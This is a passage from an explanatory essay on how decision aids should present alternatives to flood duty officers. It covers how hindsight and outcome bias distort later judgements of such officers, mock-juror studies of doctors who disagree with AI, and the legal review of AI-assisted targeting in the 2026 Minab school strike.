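But recommendations did not stop pilots from thinking. After the engine failure, all eight who had only recommendations looked at the recommended airports, and two also came up with options of their own. When Hamburg closed, all eight came up with their own options, though that does not mean they all noticed the traffic problem.

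The researchers told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table and encouraged them to think beyond it, which is help a flood officer might not get. Pilots are also used to thinking about traffic, whereas an officer may never have seen how a paved field changes a river. With eight pilots in each group, each pilot accounts for 12.5% of the group's result.

The finding about starting early may be the most useful one for a flood agency. Officers often have days of warning, so a display could mark blocked channels, wet soil and faulty gauges long before anyone has to decide. It could then add a recommendation at night, when the officer already has a plan to compare it with. The 1997 study also supports this order, since its most automated tool made a suggestion before people had worked on the problem themselves.

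### The best display depends on the task

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared similar kinds of help on two tasks and found that a different kind worked best on each. One task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. For both tasks, the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right about six and wrong about four.

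Everyone with AI help saw the AI's predicted answer. Some also saw an explanation, and others also saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. A list of probabilities is a simple way to show alternatives, though it still makes one of them look best.

On the visual puzzles, people without AI got 25% right, and those with AI got between 54% and 61%. No form of help was significantly better than showing the predicted answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people shown probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16% for those shown a language model's explanation. On the logic questions, people shown the language model's explanations did best, getting 72.5% right, compared with 47% for those shown probabilities and 48.5% for those shown only the answer. When the AI was wrong on these questions, people shown the explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the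 time, compared with 35% for those shown probabilities.

People can check a written argument about a logic question line by line. An explanation of a visual pattern may be harder to compare with the picture, and people may simply accept it. If that is the reason, an officer should benefit most from reasons they can check. For example, an officer can easily check "the upstream gauge has not changed for three hours" with a phone call, but has no similarly easy way to check "the model gives soil moisture a high weight".

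Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers, so each group had 80 chances to correct the AI. Even if all 80 were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The gap between 37.5% and 16% on the visual puzzles is about that large, and the overall test for differences in recovery fell just short of significance. The advantage of written explanations on the logic questions was much clearer.

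In an earlier stage of the work, 27 people solved visual puzzles and could change their answers as more help appeared. Their accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and did not rise further when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. An agency that chose a display by asking its officers which they preferred could therefore pick one that made them more certain but no more accurate.

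### Time and effort

People usually take longer to decide with alternatives than with one recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. In Kornowicz's experiment, people took about 41 seconds with a recommendation, 52 with evidence on request and 56 with all the evidence shown from the start. Only Le and colleagues found no difference, but their recommendation group also had evidence to read.

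These tasks were short, so the ratios are more useful than the seconds. In Kornowicz's experiment, people took 26% longer with an evidence display than with a recommendation. At that rate, an officer who could review nine rivers in an hour with recommendations could review seven with evidence displays. If the display took 68% longer, as in Benk and Miller's experiment, the officer could review five. Better decisions on those rivers might not make up for leaving the others unreviewed.

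The extra effort may be less of a problem than Miller feared. Kornowicz asked people how demanding the task was and found no significant difference between the groups. But each person made only four estimates, and more than a third of those with buttons did not open all the evidence, which spared them effort but also meant they could not benefit from what they skipped.

Alternatives can also save time if the person would otherwise have to find and compare them alone. Pilots with NASA's Emergency Landing Planner generally decided faster in bad weather than pilots with a plain list of airports. This comparison is more relevant to an agency whose officers now work from separate gauge readings and forecasts, while the puzzle experiments are more relevant to one that already gives its officers a single recommendation.

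### Wrong answers are not the same as unusual situations

Most of these experiments included wrong advice, but very few included an unusual situation:

| Study | People | How the aid could be wrong | Unusual for the aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morey and colleagues | 462 | Some misleading predictions | Not a stated aim |
| Le and colleagues | 302, plus 95 who explained their choices | Wrong on half the houses | No |
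| Kornowicz | 375 | Wrong side of 50% for 5 of 20 people | No |
| Benk and Miller | 290 | Wrong on 30% of puzzles | Not a stated aim |
| Straitouri and colleagues | 1,600 | Imperfect choice of actions | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | 207 | Wrong on 40% of questions in the main comparisons | Not a stated aim |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 | Unsuitable airport | Yes, in one scenario |

Evidence for each option could help less in unusual situations, such as a record flood, than these experiments suggest, because they tested wrong answers in ordinary cases. Nurses could do well on some of the cases that misled the algorithm, so they had the knowledge to correct it, but an officer may have no such knowledge in record rain. The evidence on the screen may also be wrong, as it was for the expensive house in Ames.

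However, an officer on an unusual night may have warnings that the puzzles lacked. An officer who sees that rainfall has broken a record has a reason to suspect the model, unlike a person looking at an ordinary house, and might therefore use a list of alternatives more carefully.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex cases of sepsis on paper or screen. The physicians saw eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. Different kinds influenced different parts of their reasoning, such as considering alternatives or resolving contradictions. But experts often cannot know at the time which treatment for sepsis is best, so a study like this is better at showing how people use information than whether it improves their decisions.

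### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test would use duty officers and real floods. It could build on the earlier proposal to compare officers with a river model trained without the worst floods. Each officer would decide whether to warn, using one of four displays: gauge readings only, a recommendation, a table of actions with evidence for and against each, or the same table followed by a recommendation. All the displays with a forecast would use the same model, so any differences in their results would come from what the officers saw.

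The unusual nights would have to include rare cases, cases outside the range of the training data, and cases where conditions have changed. The researchers could produce the first two by removing floods from the training data. For the third, they could simulate the effect of paving upstream and give some officers a warden's report about it. The aid also needs to be right on some unusual nights, because otherwise a display that made officers distrust everything would look like a success.

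Most nights should be ordinary, because officers would soon learn to doubt an aid that was wrong half the time, as in the house-price experiment. Once they have had time to trust it, they should face a record flood without being told that the test has begun. Some sessions should give them one river and others nine, with a fixed time limit.

The study would need to be larger than most existing studies with professionals. Suppose officers err on 50% of unusual nights with a recommendation and 40% with a table. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 decisions on unusual nights for each display. If each officer made four such decisions, the study would need nearly 100 officers per display, and more if some officers were consistently better than others. It would need fewer if every officer used several displays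 on different nights, but their experience with one display could affect how they used the next.

Following Joint Activity Testing, the researchers should report nights when the aid was right separately from nights when it was wrong, and missed floods separately from false alarms. They should also record how long each decision took and how many rivers the officers never reached. An agency could then choose its own weights for the errors, as in the calculation that gave a break-even factor of 54.

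If the table prevented errors on unusual nights but caused more on ordinary ones, the agency could show a recommendation in familiar conditions and switch to the table when rain was likely to break the record. The experiment should test this arrangement too, because officers would then be using the display they know less well on their hardest nights.

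## How hindsight distorts judgements of what should have been known

Even with the best available display, some floods will arrive without a warning, and the members of an inquiry will ask whether the officer should have known. They will already know that the river flooded, which can mislead them in two ways. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. They also tend to rate the same decision as worse when it ends badly, which is called outcome bias.

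Suppose the evidence on the screen indicated a 10% chance of a flood, the officer waited, and the river flooded. Hindsight bias might lead an inquiry to conclude that the evidence had indicated a 20% chance. An inquiry with outcome bias might accept the 10% figure but still judge the decision more harshly than if there had been no flood.

### How an outcome changes what people think was likely

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible results as true. Everyone then estimated how likely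 each result had been, given the passage.

| Result of the war | Average chance given by people not told any result | Average chance given by people told this result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events. In every one, people gave a result a higher chance if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, and the odds rose most for the least likely results. People holding an inquiry into a very unusual night are therefore likely to overestimate how much the officer could have foreseen.

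The outcome students were told also affected how important facts seemed to them. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. In one group of students, those told that the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a warden's call about a fallen tree may seem decisive after a flood, although nobody would have remembered it after a dry night.

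People conducting an inquiry try to set aside what they know about the outcome, and Fischhoff tested whether people can do this. He told two groups of students the result, then asked one group to answer as they would have without knowing it and the other to guess how students who did not know it had answered. Knowing the result still raised their estimates of its probability, by 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second.

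People misremember their own predictions too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An officer who tells an inquiry "I thought it might flood" may sincerely remember being much more worried than they were at the time.

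Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. The other failure may come from the same data, since that study also examined depressive symptoms and the wording of its result is almost the same.

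So the effect of short passages about distant events may be smaller than Fischhoff first found, but the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on those passages. His review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes later studies that found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings.

### Rating the same decision by its result

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to give people everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities. Baron and Hershey did this with medical decisions in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop work. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

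Twenty students rated this and other decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings, and seven said it should not. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher ratings on average to decisions that turned out well.

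Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues instead showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by at least 0.77 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count. People conducting an inquiry are in the same position as these participants, because they see only one outcome.

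Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments shows that outcome bias can make people prefer the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. The partner drew first from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. A black card suggests the mystery deck has few red ones, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. So a partner who lost the first draw and switched had decided better than one who won it and switched.

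The students took the opposite view. When the partner won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

### Judging fault after harm

Jurors in negligence cases must judge people by what they knew, or should have known, before the harm occurred. The law of war applies a similar standard to commanders. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this in a case about a flood. In a half-hour recording with slides, 76 Stanford students heard that the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no boats used the river. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river.

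One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard parallel evidence at a trial and decided whether the city should have hired one. In the trial version, the city had not hired an operator, a barge and blocks of ice had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery.

All of them were to use a rule from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

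B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of those at the trial said the city should have. These percentages match 6 people out of 25 and 29 out of 51, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

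The rule shows that hindsight bias is most likely to turn a verdict against people whose decisions were close. Suppose calling in a second duty officer costs a tenth as much as the flood damage it would prevent. The agency should call one in if the chance of such a flood is above 10%. If the chance was 6%, going without was reasonable. But if hindsight doubles the perceived odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, 6% becomes 11% and the same decision looks negligent. A chance of 1% would become only 2%, so the verdict would not change.

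Hindsight also distorts professionals' judgements of work in their own field. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that described the same care but changed the harm from temporary to permanent, or from permanent to temporary. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the harm was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

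### When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision

Someone could reply that a missed flood should count against the officer, because careless officers miss more floods than careful ones. Baron and Hershey accept a version of this argument. When people judging a decision cannot directly see what the decision-maker knew and did, the outcome is evidence about both. For example, people who know only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably suspect bad decisions.

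How strongly an error suggests carelessness depends on how often careful people make the same error. Suppose one officer in ten is careless. On ordinary nights, careful officers err 15% of the time, as in the duty officer's example, and careless ones 45%. An error then triples the odds that the officer was careless, raising the probability from 10% to 25%. On unusual nights, suppose careful officers err 40% of the time and careless ones 60%. An error then raises the probability only to about 14%. A missed record flood is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a missed ordinary one, although it will probably cause much more anger.

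The flood no longer provides even this evidence if the inquiry has a complete record of what the officer saw, when they saw it and what they did. The river is as likely to rise for a careful officer as for a careless one if both have the same information and make the same decision.

Few records are that complete. An officer may have ignored a call that nobody logged, so the flood is a good reason to look for one. In *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, Pelled considers whether courts should treat an accident as evidence of carelessness when they cannot fully observe how careful someone was. When precautions have little effect, the courts' uncertainty already leads people to take too many, and treating the accident as evidence leads them to take even more.

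People can also learn from an outcome. If moderate rain floods a valley where it used to drain safely, the agency should suspect that fields upstream have been paved and raise its forecasts. But the officer did not have that information on the night. An inquiry can use the flood to correct the model, but it should not judge the officer by the corrected forecast unless the officer had some other reason to know about the paving.

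### Returning Flight 1549 to the airport

In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost power after hitting a flock of birds near LaGuardia Airport in New York, and landed on the Hudson River without loss of life. Investigators later tested whether it could have reached a runway.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes 15 usable simulator runs in which pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed successfully in 8 runs, with 7 successes in 13 attempts at LaGuardia and 1 in 2 at Teterboro, New Jersey.

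These pilots knew in advance what would happen and what they would do. The real crew had to recognise the bird strike, find out whether the engines would restart and choose where to go. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for this before turning back to LaGuardia, and did not reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had given the best chance of survival. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes the view of Airbus, which built the plane, that a return was "technically feasible" but that the river seemed the most appropriate choice.

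Only one run included a 35-second delay, so it is weak evidence of that delay's effect, and a shorter delay might have left enough time. The captain's decision can be defended without that run, because even the pilots who turned back immediately failed in 7 of 15 attempts, and a failed return could have crashed the plane in a crowded city. As CBS News noted, the captain also could not have known that a return would succeed.

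The good outcome made this easy to accept. If the plane had broken up on the water and passengers had drowned, the seven successful landings at LaGuardia would have looked like proof that the captain chose wrongly, even though he would have made the same decision with the same information.

An agency that replays a flood could make the same mistake as a simulator test without a delay. A reviewer with only one river to study, all the gauge readings and a free morning will probably spot the problem. A fair replay would deliver each reading and phone call when it originally arrived, and would include all nine rivers if the officer was watching nine.

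### Doctors who disagreed with an AI

A decision aid adds something new to these judgements, because an inquiry can compare the person's answer with the machine's. In a study that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for that case:

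| What the jurors learned about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case did not mention AI | Over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, with a figure for how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all four versions. Bernstein thinks that jurors may assume AI "gets everything perfect" and that error rates correct this impression.

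The jurors may have been right to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the bleed, because the alert was evidence and rejecting evidence can be a fault. How serious a fault depends on how often such alerts are false. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a bleed, and flags 90% of the bleeds and 10% of the other scans. It will flag 9 scans correctly and 99 wrongly. A jury sees only one of the 9 correct alerts, but for a radiologist reading the scans, an alert means only about an 8% chance of a bleed. That is a good reason to look again, but far from proof of a bleed.

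A follow-up study suggests that jurors also care how the radiologist reached the decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the alert.

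*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on how people judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice about treatment. The researchers recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed the checks. Participants read about an AI that recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

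| Dose the AI recommended | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Doctors who rejected the very high dose got lower ratings than those who gave it, even though rejecting it was normal practice. But in every case, the advice they rejected turned out to be right. Participants may have rated them lower for disagreeing with an AI, or for rejecting any advice that later proved correct. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every patient was harmed.

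These incentives could be bad for a flood agency, because officers who expect more blame for wrongly overriding a forecast than for following a wrong one will tend to follow the forecast. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, sees a similar problem in hospitals, where radiologists order more follow-up tests when they fear disagreeing with an AI, and patients bear the anxiety and the cost.

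Drug-safety alerts create this problem on a larger scale. In many hospitals, doctors override most of them, often for good reasons. A doctor who overrides 30 alerts a day will override 6,000 in 200 working days. If one of these patients comes to harm, the record will contain an alert that warned of exactly that harm, and a lawyer has no reason to mention the other 5,999. In 2012, Susan Ridgely and Michael Greenberg argued that fear of liability also discourages hospitals and software companies from removing unimportant alerts. Those alerts make it harder for doctors to take the important ones seriously.

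### The right answer on a long list

Aids that show alternatives could expose officers to the same kind of blame. After a flood, an inquiry may find the right explanation on the officer's list and overlook the other explanations listed with it. This is an inference from research on hindsight and on single alerts, since no experiment appears to have tested it on aids that show many alternatives.

Fischhoff's *Judgment and Decision Making* credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor with showing how hindsight led people to blame Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander there, for missing signals that were buried in noise. Wohlstetter wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". Radiologists face the same problem with X-rays. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it and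 find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it.

Suppose the duty officer's aid lists eight possible problems each night, such as a blocked culvert or a stuck gauge, and gives each a 2% chance. Over 50 nights, the officer sees 400 entries, and about eight of them come true. If one of those eight contributes to a flood, the inquiry will find it in the log. Checking every entry would have taken the officer 80 minutes a night, at ten minutes each.

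A reviewer learns little about an officer by finding the true outcome on the list, because the designer meant the list to include it. If the prediction set contains the true outcome on 90% of flood nights, a reviewer can say "it was on the screen" after nine floods in ten, however careful the officers are.

A better test is to ask what would have happened if the officer had acted on every entry with the same probability and the same stakes. This can excuse an officer who left one of the 400 entries unchecked, but it can also show that an officer was wrong. In the earlier table of actions, with a 9% chance of an ordinary flood, evacuating the riverside became cheaper than waiting once the chance of a record flood passed 2%. If the screen showed 5% and the officer had no reason to doubt the figures, waiting was a mistake, and equally so on the 19 nights in 20 when no record flood came.

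A list might also protect the officer. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after considering other ways events could have turned out. A log would show an inquiry those other possibilities if it included the evidence for and against each option, not just a recommendation. An aid such as NASA's Emergency Landing Planner could reduce hindsight bias after an air accident if its record showed each runway's risks as well as its name.

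Bernstein's method could show which effect is stronger. All the mock jurors would read about the same missed flood, but the officer's log would contain either a recommendation to wait, a list of three possibilities, or a list of twenty. Half the jurors would also see the probability of each entry.

### Reviewing decisions without their outcomes

Warning reviewers about hindsight is the simplest remedy, but it does not seem to work. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, some of the trial participants heard the judge explain the influence of hindsight and ask them to consider other possible outcomes. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of participants who heard no such instruction. Fischhoff concludes in his review that warnings have "no discernible effect", although people might do better if they are helped to reconstruct what others saw at the time. In earlier studies,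 paying people for unbiased answers and urging them to try harder had also failed.

Hiding the outcome is more promising. In 1989, Wexler and Schopp suggested splitting trials so that a jury would decide on negligence before learning the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete cure, but saw large practical difficulties. Jurors would guess that something had gone wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial.

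An agency can hide the outcome more easily by mixing the file from the flood with files from nine dry nights that had similar forecasts. Reviewers from another region, with place names removed, would rate all ten decisions using only what the officer had at the time. If they criticise the decision to wait on all ten nights, the agency's usual practice is too relaxed, and the officer on the flood night was following it when a flood happened to come. The officer probably missed something if the reviewers criticise only the flood night.

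When a flood sets a record, the agency won't have nine similar nights to mix it in with. It could instead follow the method of the anaesthetist study and write a second version of the file in which the river stays within its banks. Half the reviewers would read each version, and the difference between the two groups' ratings would measure how much the outcome affected them.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes the bias, but also any legitimate evidence the outcome provides. The agency could therefore have reviewers record a rating before telling them about the flood. They could then change the rating only by naming a fact about what the officer knew or did that came to light because of the flood, such as the unlogged call.

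All of this depends on good records made at the time, since people misremember their own predictions. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images. In an interview with the medical journal AJMC (2026), Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard also stressed careful documentation. But the mock jurors' reaction to a rejected alert suggests that a partial record can be worse for the doctor than none. A flood agency should therefore save what the screen showed, how many rivers the officer was watching, the probability of each entry, the time it appeared, and the aid's error rate on similar nights.

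On an unusual night, a low recorded probability excuses an officer only if they had no reason, such as knowing about the model's ceiling, to distrust it. Officers could write down their own estimate and a one-line reason before seeing the forecast, as the radiologist in the follow-up study read the scan before seeing the AI's alert. An inquiry could then see what the officer believed that night, but writing the note would take time that an officer responsible for nine rivers may not have.

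The agency could review decisions every month without waiting for a disaster. Reviewers would rate the decisions made on a random sample of nights without being told the outcomes. Most of those nights will have ended well, so the reviews would also find bad decisions that did no harm only because of luck. Inquiries that look only at floods miss those decisions, and the officers who made them may repeat them on a night when the river rises.

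## Judging a commander who used an aid: the law and the Minab school strike

Military commanders also decide on incomplete information, and the people who judge them later know how the attack turned out. Since the 1940s, the law of armed conflict has aimed to keep that knowledge from affecting the verdict. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces had software that could search far more records than anyone could read, and accounts conflict over whether it helped cause the strike.

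### The Rendulic rule and the duty to check

In late 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway and expected Soviet forces to follow. He had his troops remove the population and destroy the houses so that the Soviet army would find no shelter, but the pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction could well look unnecessary in retrospect. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

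Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. It protects commanders who were wrong about the facts if they had tried to establish them. The tribunal expected a commander to consider all the factors and possibilities. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, it declared that commanders have to rely on information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

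Article 57 of the treaty also requires people who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this duty as binding custom. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A soldier under fire may have seconds to check a target, while the planners of an attack on a fixed building may have years.

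Several other tests can apply to the same strike:

| Legal question | Who it concerns | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Did they fail to verify the target? | Anyone who plans or approves an attack | Whether they did everything feasible to check it |
| Did they commit the war crime of attacking civilians? | Anyone who orders or carries out an attack | Whether they intended it; lawyers disagree about recklessness |
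| Is a military commander liable for a subordinate's crime? | Military commanders | Whether they knew or should have known, and failed to act |
| Is a civilian superior liable for a subordinate's crime? | Civilian superiors | Whether they knew, or consciously disregarded clear information, and failed to act |
| Did they neglect a duty under US military law? | Members of the US forces | Whether they knew of the duty, or should have, and neglected it |

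Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets the tests for when superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes. Just Security applies the civilian test to military commanders, which makes them seem better protected than they are. But even under the military test, "should have known", a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, so the commander is not liable under Article 28 if everyone below made an honest mistake.

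### When an aid can search more than a person can read

Additional Protocol I's version of the test for superiors is whether they "had information" that should have alerted them. In its 2001 *Čelebići* judgment, the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the information only had to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. That rule is reasonable for a stack of reports on a desk, but a commander whose staff can search millions of records has all of them available in much the same sense.

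Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military AI, argues that decision aids make the "should have known" test impossible to meet. This could happen if an aid finds more records than people have time to read. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Suppose an aid finds 300 records that mention each target or its surroundings, and a person needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take ten hours per target, so 340 targets a day would require more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. If one record mentions a school, investigators will find it afterwards, because they know which target to search and what to search for.

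An aid could also make the test too easy, because a commander could say that the software had searched everything and flagged nothing, so there was no reason for doubt. Both arguments depend on equating what software can reach with what a person knows or could know. A fairer test would be whether a careful person, in the time available beforehand, would have run a search that brought up the record in a form they could recognise. A person can check whether any of 300 records describes civilian use of the building without reading them all. If that check took 15 minutes per target, about 11 people could do it for all 340 targets.

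Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, is more concerned with how aids change the person using them. The legal test is what a reasonable military commander, meaning a trained and competent one, would have decided in similar conditions with the information known at the time. Commanders must decide, among other things, whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Dorsey argues that aids encourage commanders to treat this judgement as arithmetic. Some forces already use a cut-off, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. Commanders who get such estimates from software may fix on the first number they see, stop checking it, and gradually lose the ability to make the judgement themselves. They could then approve attacks that the software appears to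 justify but the law forbids.

Another danger is that if most commanders come to rely on an aid in this way, one who does the same will look reasonable by comparison, and the standard will fall without any change in the law. An aid can attach probabilities to its answers, as weather models do, so Dorsey overstates her case when she writes that such data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. But an estimate of civilian deaths also depends on what kind of building the planners think they are attacking. Just Security points out that if they believed the Minab school was an empty military facility, they would have expected few civilian deaths, and the strike would have seemed proportionate.

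### What is established about the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school is next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building used to be part of that base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the site gained a fence, three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, and lost its watchtowers. The school had also had an online presence for years. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) found from satellite images that a wall separated the school from the rest of the compound. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* finds no indication that any part of the building was in military use.

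Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States has fired in this war. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

The details are less certain. In March, Just Security described three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved students. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission later counted two hits on the school, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had gone.

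Estimates of the death toll have mostly fallen. In March, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) cited a report of at least 175 deaths, and *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) gave the same figure in April. Just Security gave at least 165. In September, the UN mission put the number at 156 or more. Minab's prosecutor also counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev, who cites independent investigators' count of 157, including 123 children. The Associated Press called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

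### Conflicting accounts of the cause

Most of what the public knows about why the strike happened comes from unnamed officials. In March, several news organisations reported the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry. According to these reports, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies information about possible targets, still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command used this entry to plan the strike without checking that it was current. The inquiry was looking at whether an AI system had contributed, but officials thought this unlikely.

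In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor on 18 March, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. These sources said the analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or even an internet search could have found the school.

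His article also describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Maven combines images and other data in one program, can suggest and rank targets, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to Albergotti, the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was probably on a list of fixed targets compiled over decades.

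People would have reviewed such a target in the last day or two before the strike, and lawyers also examined the list, but this human approval may not have been much of a check. As Just Security notes, a lawyer who relied on the same outdated entry would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer with only a current image might not have known what had changed. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) similarly questions whether a "human in the loop" can meet the legal duties.

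Later reports suggested that the military had more reason to doubt the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a *Los Angeles Times* report, says an analyst had earlier noted that the site was a school, but the military missed the note. In July, Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so the claim's reliability depends on CNN's unnamed sources.

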